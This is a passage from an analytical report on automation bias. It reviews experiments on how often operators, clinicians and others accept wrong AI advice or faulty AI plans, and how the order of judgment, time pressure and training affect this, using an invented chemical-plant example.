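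Only the currency plan improved. It put the two transactions the user wanted into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and a tutorial had taught them the format. The task never succeeded when participants couldn't edit the plan, and it succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could. Because the plan broke the tool's formatting rules rather than relying on a false assumption about the world, the study is stronger evidence that editing often fails to repair plans than that people leave false premises alone.

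The study also gives a reason to doubt that editing creates false confidence, because people who could edit the plans were significantly less confident in them than people who had no control over the plans or the actions. Doubting a plan may not help people much if they can't find the fault. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear structure made them look right, and one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

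Participants were somewhat better at catching mistakes while the agent was acting. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Of the participants who could correct its actions, 22% to 23% got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. This may be because they could compare a specific itinerary with the request. More than three quarters of them still failed, and in a control room the first visible sign of a mistake could come too late.

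A person can also ask the model to revise its own plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 people and a puzzle in which a robot moves balls between rooms. GPT-4o wrote the plans, and half of them were wrong. In one condition, participants chose one of two lines in the plan and the model rewrote everything from that line onwards, though the new version could still be wrong.

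On average, participants judged 1.38 out of two plans correctly with this refinement and 1.52 without it. Their trust in the planner afterwards averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale with refinement and 3.85 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and examine it less critically. That is plausible, but the trust ratings are also hard to compare because participants without refinement learned whether the plan was right before giving theirs, and finding out that a plan was wrong would lower anyone's rating. Revision may increase trust without improving judgment, but the study doesn't establish this.

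### How a wrong premise survives local edits

Later steps in a plan usually depend on earlier ones, so a mistake at the start affects everything that follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, and that the plan works 90% of the time if the diagnosis is right and never if it is wrong. The plan then has a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% chance of working. An operator who perfects every step after the diagnosis can raise this to at most 70%. To do better, the operator has to find out whether the diagnosis is right.

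Some editing tools make it easy to work on one part of a plan and leave the rest alone. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a tool that displays a plan as a diagram. Each box is a task for an AI agent, and arrows show which tasks use the results of others. Users can edit the diagram directly or write a comment for a language model to act on. The comment can apply to the whole plan or only to selected boxes.

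When a user comments on selected boxes, the tool gives the model only those boxes and a description of their inputs and outputs, and keeps the rest of the plan unchanged. This is sensible when the rest is right, because the model can't damage it. But if the selected boxes use a wrong result from an earlier task, the model isn't given the task that produced it. At the invented plant, an operator who selected "cut the feed by 10%" and asked for a faster response might get a larger feed cut, because the diagnosis would be outside the selection.

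The diagram might also help users find a bad premise, since they can run one task at a time and inspect its result before continuing. In a study of the tool, 13 volunteers from an industry research lab combined different kinds of editing and made trade-offs between effort, control and risk. A user's choice of edit is probably a poor guide to whether they would notice a false premise. Testing that would require an experiment with false premises planted in the plans.

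### Directing attention to the premise

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions about a plan makes people less likely to accept bad work. They gave 214 participants writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Three of the four groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could see the draft. The first had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, the second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third had to do both.

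The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they did not increase mental effort. They may have worked better than the "what if" questions because looking for assumptions makes people think about what the plan depends on, while changing a step keeps them thinking within the plan. Asking both kinds of question may have been useless or even harmful. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so an employer who chose by staff preference might well pick the less effective kind.

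Naming an assumption is easier than checking it. In a writing task, participants can often compare the plan with the instructions in front of them. But the operator at the hypothetical plant could correctly write "this assumes that the cooling works", look at the frozen flow reading and carry on.

A developer can also display the reason for each important action. When pilots had to judge automatically generated emergency descent plans quickly, some aspects of their reasoning improved if the plan included the rationale for critical actions. Although fluent explanations have been found to make people accept wrong answers, a rationale tied to an action shows what the action is for, so the pilot can check whether the aircraft is really in that situation. Similarly, "Cut the feed by 10% because there is too much feed in the reactor" gives an operator a premise to check, which "Cut the feed by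 10%" leaves out.

Explanations that identified a specific error also helped in Chen's robot puzzle, where participants judged an average of 1.76 out of two plans correctly, significantly more than 1.52. But participants learned from those explanations whether the plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. An AI system that has misdiagnosed a fault can't give its operator that information.

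Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. The system at the invented plant would similarly display "excess feed" and "cooling failure" side by side, with the evidence for each. The researchers warned that people might fixate on the options shown and miss a better one. The radiologists who received lists of diagnoses from GPT-4 seem to have had a similar problem.

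### How far the results apply to safety-critical work

Booking a trip is a poor model of running a chemical plant. Participants in the errands study earned a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and no one could get hurt. Few would have had training in supervising an agent. Trained operators know their equipment and follow procedures, which should help them spot some bad plans. But they often have less time and more to watch, and their system's good record gives them more reason to accept its plan. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, so the failure rates from the errands study and the robot puzzle are a poor guide to how often a nurse or plant operator would fail.

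The pilot experiment is much closer to real work because it used professionals, a task from their own job and, for the third flight, real weather data. Layton and colleagues also found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and how much flying they had done, which makes it less likely that the problem affects only beginners. However, the pilots sat at a desktop computer without a crew, passengers or other duties, and had only about an hour and a half to learn the program. Only four of them chose the bad route after an automatic suggestion.

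The way the pilots went wrong is likely to apply more widely than the numbers. Whenever a finished plan saves operators from working through the data, they may never see the detail that would have made them doubt the plan. An employer can test for this by giving its operators plans with a false premise in a simulator and recording which evidence they look at. Recording only whether they change the plan would count shallow revisions as successes.

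### Reviewing one faulty plan at the invented plant

The AI's plan at the hypothetical plant depends on two claims about the reactor, that it has too much feed and that its cooling works. The table compares an operator who makes a superficial change to this plan on the night of the accident with one who tests its premise.

| Minutes after the first alarm | Surface edit | Test of the premise |
|---|---|---|
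| 1 | Changes the feed cut from 10% to 15% | Cuts the feed by 10%, as recommended |
| 2 | Decides to check again at minute 5 instead of simply waiting | Radios a field worker to read the pressure gauge in the pump house |
| 5 | Sees a normal cooling flow on the screen and cuts the feed further | Hears that the cooling is failing and starts the standby pump |
| 10 | The relief valve opens and releases toxic gas | The valve stays shut |

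The first operator changes the plan three times and may be working harder than the second. But each change only adjusts how much to cut the feed and for how long. The check at minute 5 relies on the frozen sensor, so it can't reveal the mistake.

The second operator asks what must be true for the plan to work, and then what evidence could show that it isn't. The screen can't provide that evidence about the cooling, so the operator needs the gauge. The operator can do this without rejecting the AI's plan or already knowing the right diagnosis. The feed cut does little harm, so it can go ahead while the field worker walks to the pump house. If the first step were dangerous or impossible to undo, the operator would have to test the premise before acting.

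A reading can take three of the ten minutes, so a call after minute seven could bring the answer too late. Even a call at minute six would leave only about a minute to start the pump. An operator who first spends several minutes improving the feed cut may have no time left for the test.

The test would also be unnecessary on most nights. If the operator called for a reading all 100 times a year that several alarms go off together, the field worker would spend at most five hours a year on it. That seems a small burden compared with a release of toxic gas, although the worker might sometimes be needed elsewhere during an alarm. The employer could make the call part of the alarm procedure, so that it wouldn't depend on a night operator doubting a plan that looks reasonable.

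## Measuring how often people fail when the advice is wrong

Skitka's students did better overall with their automated aid, but much worse on the few events where it failed. An employer therefore needs to measure separately how often its operators fail when the advice is wrong.

### What the average hides

Suppose the employer at the invented plant runs 1,000 simulated alarms. One group of operators handles them with the AI's help, and a similar group without it. The AI is right in 900, a lower share than its 95% record in service, because the employer has included extra faults that the AI diagnoses badly.

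| Operator errors | AI right (900 alarms) | AI wrong (100 alarms) | All 1,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 171 (19%) | 30 (30%) | 201 (20.1%) |
| With the AI | 45 (5%) | 60 (60%) | 105 (10.5%) |

The AI cuts the total from 201 errors to 105, but errors double in the cases where it is wrong. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do. The AI prevents 126 errors where it is right and adds 30 where it is wrong. If an error in a wrong-advice case does h times as much harm as any other error, the system does net harm when:

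30h > 126, or h > 4.2

This could easily be true if the AI mostly fails on rare, severe faults. Mishandling a cooling failure can release toxic gas, while mishandling excess feed may only spoil a batch. The employer can't learn h from the error counts, so it has to look at what would have happened in each case where the advice was wrong.

The threshold also depends on how often the AI is wrong. At its usual 95% accuracy, the AI would be wrong in 50 of every 1,000 alarms. If operators failed at the same rates as in the test, the AI would prevent 133 errors and add 15, and the threshold would rise to about 8.9. An employer should therefore measure the failure rates separately for right and wrong advice, then weight them by how often it expects each in service.

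### Subtracting the errors people make anyway

On the 100 alarms where the AI gave wrong advice, operators made 60 errors with the AI and 30 without it. The difference of 30 is a net increase, and it doesn't show which of the 60 errors the AI caused. If seeing a bad diagnosis prompted a few operators to correct a mistake of their own, the AI must have caused more than 30 new errors.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with this kind of baseline. In it, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one, and for the remaining three it gave no alerts.

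The students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. They withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of cases with a false alert against it, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

With incorrect alerts, the failure rate was 77.8% for missing dangerous drugs and 64.3% for withholding drugs unnecessarily. Students missed almost half of the dangerous drugs without any software, so the incorrect alerts account for only a little over a third of the misses, but they account for almost nine tenths of the withheld drugs. Without the baselines, a hospital would probably have concluded that the software's failure to warn was a bigger problem than its false alarms.

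By the same figures, these alerts would reduce the total number of errors of both kinds as long as they were wrong for fewer than about one patient in three, so the average can improve even when a system is often wrong.

If people are more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, that alone does not show that the wrong advice did harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, with no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. The researchers interpret this gap as overreliance. That may be correct, but the lack of a gain on the 76 questions does not show that the wrong advice made people less accurate.

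### Recording the first judgment

To count negative consultations, researchers also need each operator's judgment from before the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and set out the possible combinations of first judgment, advice and final decision. These are the most useful ones for safety:

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
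|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The operator resisted wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The operator accepted wrong advice but may have erred anyway |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Researchers disagree about whether the third row counts as overreliance. Ten of the 22 experiments used a simple definition that includes it. Another ten used a newer approach that excludes it because the person never changed their mind. Excluding it also has a drawback, since the AI's agreement may have stopped the person from looking further and finding the mistake.

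Suppose the operators with the AI in the invented test first give their own judgment and, like the unaided group, are right in 70 of the 100 alarms where the advice is wrong. After seeing the advice, they are right in only 40, so at least 30 of their errors are negative consultations. Those 30 are 3% of all 1,000 alarms, but 43% of the 70 in which an operator had the right answer and the AI contradicted it.

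A published rate of negative consultations, in which people drop a correct decision for a computer's wrong advice, means little unless we know how often the advice was wrong. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians did this in 6% of all cases. That would be 12% of the cases with wrong advice if the computer was wrong half the time, but 60% if it was wrong a tenth of the time.

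Some studies report only the net change in accuracy between first and final judgments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. More people may have switched from a right answer to a wrong one than these figures suggest, because anyone who switched from wrong to right would cancel one of them out.

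Employers should also track under-reliance, because measures against overreliance can increase it. Suppose the invented plant warned its operators so strongly about the AI that their errors fell from 60 to 40 in wrong-advice cases but rose from 45 to 90 in the other 900 alarms. Total errors would rise from 105 to 130.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites evidence that people rely more on AI if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A test that always asks for people's own judgment first may therefore underestimate how often operators will fail in a control room where the AI's diagnosis appears with the alarm.

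### Running a test

An employer could run the test like this:

1. Collect past cases in which the true cause is now known, along with what the AI system actually displayed. Choose some right outputs, some wrong ones and some middling ones, such as a diagnosis that names the right fault but understates its severity. Include cases in which the system displayed nothing.
2. Recruit the operators who will use the system, and give them their usual time limits and other duties.
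3. Have each operator handle some cases with the AI and others without it, and vary which cases these are, so that every case has both aided and unaided results.
4. In some sessions, record the operator's judgment before the advice appears. In others, show the advice immediately, as the real system would.
5. Compare aided with unaided errors separately for right, middling and wrong outputs.

Partly accurate outputs matter because a system is rarely either perfect or useless, and an operator may find a half-right diagnosis harder to reject than an absurd one. The Ohio State study of nurses, for example, used predictions ranging from very accurate to very misleading.

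The employer should also record what operators did. Asking whether they trust the system is a poor substitute, and asking how confident they are is not much better. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when their decision support suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not rise and fall with the system's accuracy.

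Waiting for the AI to make enough mistakes in normal use would take too long. An employer needs about 92 cases of wrong advice to estimate a failure rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. The AI at the invented plant makes five mistakes a year, so collecting 92 cases would take more than 18 years. Even 92 may be too few if they come from a handful of operators, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

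### What the Qazi trial shows about training

Training people to be critical of AI is an obvious remedy, and a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan tested physicians who had received such training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

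The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

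The 73.3% is an average over cases with right and wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group must have scored about 62% on the other three. The actual score could be higher or lower, since physicians who noticed one error might have also distrusted good recommendations.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have done alone. In another trial, which Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues found that 50 physicians scored a median of 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they also had GPT-4. The two trials used different cases, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that 73.3% might be no worse than physicians would score without AI.

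There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to a hospital. The cases were written descriptions, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, all the physicians came from one country, and the trial was small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrollment of 50, but the results cover 44.

Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. They might have scored much lower. A trial could measure the effect of training by randomly assigning physicians to training or no training, and giving some in each group error-free advice and others flawed advice. Adding participants who work without AI would supply the missing baseline.

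Training may also have different effects when the advice is right and when it is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models may help physicians more when the physicians are also trained in AI. A course could teach doctors to get better answers from a system without teaching them to recognize its mistakes.

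This is partly because recognizing a mistake often takes medical knowledge that a course on AI doesn't supply. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and attempts to correct only the bias have had inconsistent results. General warnings seem to have similar limits. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, but most still followed the false alerts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, has since tested more specific warning cues.

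A course certificate or a better average score is weak evidence that operators will catch the AI's mistakes, so an employer that relies on training as a safeguard should test trained operators on cases where the AI's advice is wrong.

### Nurses with written cases and experts at their own work

Failure rates in other studies vary widely. One of the more worrying results comes from *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a pilot study of 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short patient descriptions with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation, and in 11 of them the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%).

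On average, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them. A hospital therefore shouldn't infer from a lower trust rating that staff will reject the advice. The result doesn't prove, however, that individuals accepted advice they knew to be bad.

The 50% is an acceptance rate. It is weak evidence of how many errors the AI caused, because no group worked without the AI and participants never gave their own diagnosis. Most were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all of these diagnoses independently. The researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials.

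The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, and half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case. Without the missing answers, participants rejected only 13.2% of the right recommendations and accepted 51.7% of the wrong ones. Running out of time in a control room is a different failure from rejecting good advice, so a test should record it separately.

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey is more reassuring about experts. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who have no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. Two more tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that didn't match their work. Three tested experts on tasks like their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. The counts for the studies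 that found bias add up to ten rather than nine, so they are approximate.

If people rely on AI mainly because they have no reason to make an effort, the pilot study may overestimate how often nurses accept wrong advice at work. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI when classifying images from their own specialty.

But the survey relies on a handful of studies, and counting them gives a small study that missed an effect the same weight as a large one that found none. In many of the studies that found bias, people also had to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. The harder task may explain some of the difference that Ziadeh and Knoche attribute to motivation.

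Strong evidence also shows that experts can fail badly at familiar work. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reports in detail, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These numbers probably overstate the danger in a screening clinic, because the AI was fictitious, it was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

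Together, the studies suggest that expertise and a real stake in the outcome reduce overreliance without eliminating it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many more medical studies, likewise found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. No one has established a failure rate that an employer can use as is. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so even the standard measures have hardly been tested on people who do the job.

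### When the AI's mistakes become rare

If the AI is wrong once in ten alarms, an operator who checks every diagnosis finds a mistake in about every tenth check. If the error rate falls to one in a hundred, the operator finds a mistake in only about every hundredth check and may start skipping checks. Improving the AI could therefore make operators less likely to catch each remaining mistake.

The evidence that people become less careful after a run of good advice is mostly indirect. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which people reported more trust and reliance when advice came from a more accurate model. Their own pilot study doesn't show the effect. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted it, compared with 50% for wrong recommendations overall. But this doesn't show how people would respond after months of good advice.

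Even if the effect is large, a better AI can still be safer. Suppose the AI in the invented test made 50 mistakes in 1,000 alarms instead of 100. If the operators missed all 50, there would be fewer errors in wrong-advice cases than the original 60. But an employer who still expected the operators to catch 40% of the AI's mistakes would badly overestimate how much protection they provided.

This makes testing difficult, because researchers need many wrong-advice cases to measure a failure rate, but seeing many may make operators more cautious. The invented plant's test, with one wrong diagnosis in ten, might therefore find a lower failure rate than would occur in normal operation. To check for this, the employer could give some operators a long run of correct diagnoses before giving them a single wrong one. This test would be slow, since each operator would provide only one result, but it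 would be closer to an ordinary year at the plant.

### When the operator and the AI fail together

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI can improve safety if its mistakes differ from those of the person using it. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same hazard 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). If the person is tired and misses 50% of hazards, adding the same AI would reduce missed hazards to 15%.

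The calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges that the danger is greatest when human and AI errors tend to occur in the same cases, but he expects an advisory system's errors to remain largely uncorrelated with people's lapses of attention.

In the invented test of 1,000 alarms, the AI is wrong on 10% and unaided operators are wrong on 20.1%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 20 alarms. But unaided operators err on 30 of the 100 alarms the AI gets wrong, because some faults are hard for both. When operators can see the AI's diagnosis, they err on 60 of those 100, three times the number expected if the errors were independent.

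The rise from 20 to 30 comes from difficulties that the operator and the AI share, such as the frozen flow sensor on the night of the accident, while the rise from 30 to 60 comes from the advice itself. Presenting the advice differently might reduce the second rise, but substantially reducing the first requires evidence from another source, such as the pump-house gauge.

There is some direct evidence from breast screening that people tend to miss the cancers that the AI misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. Still, the drop occurred with prompts that were supposed to be the kind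 of additional safety layer that Radpour recommends.

Radpour also treats false alarms as mostly a nuisance compared with missed hazards. That may often be true in a laboratory, but the students in the prescribing experiment responded to false alerts by withholding drugs that patients needed.

An employer can estimate how often the AI and the operator will both fail by multiplying the AI's error rate by the rate at which operators fail when its advice is wrong. The invented plant has 100 alarms a year. The AI is wrong on 5% of them, and operators fail to correct it on 60% of those, so both fail on 3 alarms a year (100 × 5% × 60%). Using the unaided operators' overall error rate of about 20% instead of the 60% would give an estimate of only one.

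## How much time to think, and at what point

An employer whose operators let 60% of the AI's mistakes through could try giving them longer to decide. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this reduces overreliance, partly because some cut the time people had before they saw the advice and others cut the time they had afterwards.

### What less time does

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study that counted negative consultations, tested time pressure on 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help. Two weeks later they did it again, this time with an AI's estimate visible. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen.

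The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. With the AI's help, participants changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each). In these reversals, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and with 19 widely scattered cases in each condition, it could easily be due to chance.

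There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the AI's answers when hurried. On a scale similar to weight of advice, their average reliance was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. For the reversals alone, the figures were 0.65 and 0.58, according to an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). So hurried experts gave up correct answers no more often, but when they did, they may have ended up further from the truth.

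The 7% may overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. Experts sometimes disagree with themselves when they estimate the same image two weeks apart, so some of the 38 reversals could be ordinary inconsistency. A countdown also poorly reproduces a pathologist's real time pressure, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a much larger effect in people without special expertise. Their 316 participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants had a clock and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed. Some saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle,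 while others had to give their own answer first.

| | No clock | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong or inferior advice, shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice, shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy, advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% |
| Accuracy, no AI | 66% | 51% |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown with the puzzle | 76 | 41 |
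| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown after a first answer | 79 | 55 |

The rise from 41% to 59% was statistically significant, but Swaroop and colleagues call the rise from 36% to 44% marginal. Both figures overstate the danger somewhat, because they include people who accepted an inferior medicine that would still have worked.

People under time pressure were worse at rejecting the AI's bad advice, but average accuracy again hides this. Time pressure lowered accuracy by only about three points for people with AI advice, compared with 15 for people without it. So the AI helped most, on average, when people were hurried. An employer that switched it off during emergencies to prevent overreliance could easily make decisions worse.

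In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues turned the clock on and off every five minutes. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle did not rise significantly when the clock was on (56% against 51%). This may be because people who had worked under the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared. If operators do the same, they may rush a decision after a frantic hour even when they have plenty of time.

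In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels played drone operators who decided whether to attack. They had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without AI recommendations. The researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance, but reported no effect of time or AI on how often participants attacked. They didn't report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether overreliance increased.

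Participants did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. Salatino and colleagues say the effect of time supports the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. This is weak support, because people can feel less responsible for a hurried decision without having followed any advice.

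### Why the experiments disagree

Other researchers have found that people under time pressure rely on automation less. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people look for dangerous items in X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites the experiment as evidence that people rely on automation less in urgent situations. Salatino and colleagues cite it as a warning, because performance fell under pressure and participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations.

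Both descriptions could be accurate. Reliance includes following good advice, so people can rely on a system less overall and still accept many of its mistakes. They may mainly have stopped following advice that would have helped them. Readers told that "time pressure reduced reliance" therefore need to know whether the additional advice people rejected was mostly right or wrong.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024) looked at the mistakes separately, in an experiment where people received automated advice on assigning unmanned vehicles to missions. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants with 12 seconds to decide caught fewer of the system's errors than those with 25.

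The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on when it occurs. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people make an initial decision, see an AI recommendation and then make a final decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, cutting the time for the initial decision did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while cutting the time for the final decision usually reduced it. These effects varied with the task.

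One possible explanation is that people in a hurry settle for whichever answer they already have. That is the AI's answer if its advice arrives with the case, but their own if they have already given one, because sticking to it is quicker than weighing up a new one. This would explain why time pressure in the alien puzzles increased overreliance most when the advice came with the puzzle. It also fits the pathologists, who saw the AI's estimate next to the image two weeks after making their own. But none of these experiments was designed to test the explanation, and it doesn't predict what happens when people have plenty of time.

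People who spend longer on a decision after seeing an AI's advice don't necessarily use the time to check it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's prediction and then decided again. When the AI gave a written explanation, participants spent about four times as long on the second decision as when it gave none, and they were much more likely to switch to its answer. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read written explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong and they were right (73% of cases) as when the AI was right and they were wrong (77%).

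A slow decision isn't always a careful one, either. In the same study, participants who took more than 20 seconds over their final choice were right 67% of the time, compared with 75% for those who took less than two seconds. This is probably because hard cases take longer, not because thinking longer makes people less accurate. An employer or investigator who looks only at how long an operator took could wrongly conclude that a quick decision was careless or that a slow one was careful.

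These experiments also cover a very narrow range of times. With 4 seconds instead of 15, people may not have time to read the screen. The operator at the invented chemical plant has ten minutes, and none of the results shows how one minute of thought compares with five. The experiments are better evidence about when to give people time to think than about how much time to give them.

### Pressure from a clock and pressure from money

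A time limit can make people rush more than they need to. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Participants could earn $0.50 for each correct answer. In one condition they earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds, and in another they lost $0.80 for each wrong answer.

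Participants given a 30-second limit used only about 20 seconds on average. Their accuracy fell slightly, and they made worse use of both right and wrong advice, though this second effect was not statistically significant. One participant admitted to just going along with the AI on the timed reviews. A large countdown on a plant's alarm screen might therefore reduce the thinking time it is supposed to protect.

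The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their results barely changed. This may be because the task was to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, which people can hardly do. Extra care helps only if there is evidence to find, and an operator who spends four more minutes looking at a frozen sensor's reading is also unlikely to find any.

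### Judging first and seeing the advice second

If people in a hurry rely on the answer they already have, an employer can try to make sure that answer is their own by having the system hide its advice until the operator has recorded a judgment.

The most direct recent test is *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). For each of 12 classroom scenarios, 240 trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Yan randomly assigned them to judge each scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were deliberately misleading. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched those chosen by an expert panel.

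| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, the group that judged first did about as well as the group without AI. The group that saw the advice first did worse, even though they spent somewhat longer on the task than the group that judged first, and they reread the scenario after answering and could change their answer. This suggests that the order can matter more than the amount of time. Yan warns against reading too much into the comparison with the no-AI group, because the procedures differed slightly.

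The bottom row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. The difference with good advice was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. This matters a great deal when the AI is usually right. Suppose judging first really did gain 16.2 percentage points on wrong advice and lose 1.0 on right advice. It would then reduce the total number of errors only if:

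16.2 × (share of wrong advice) > 1.0 × (share of right advice)

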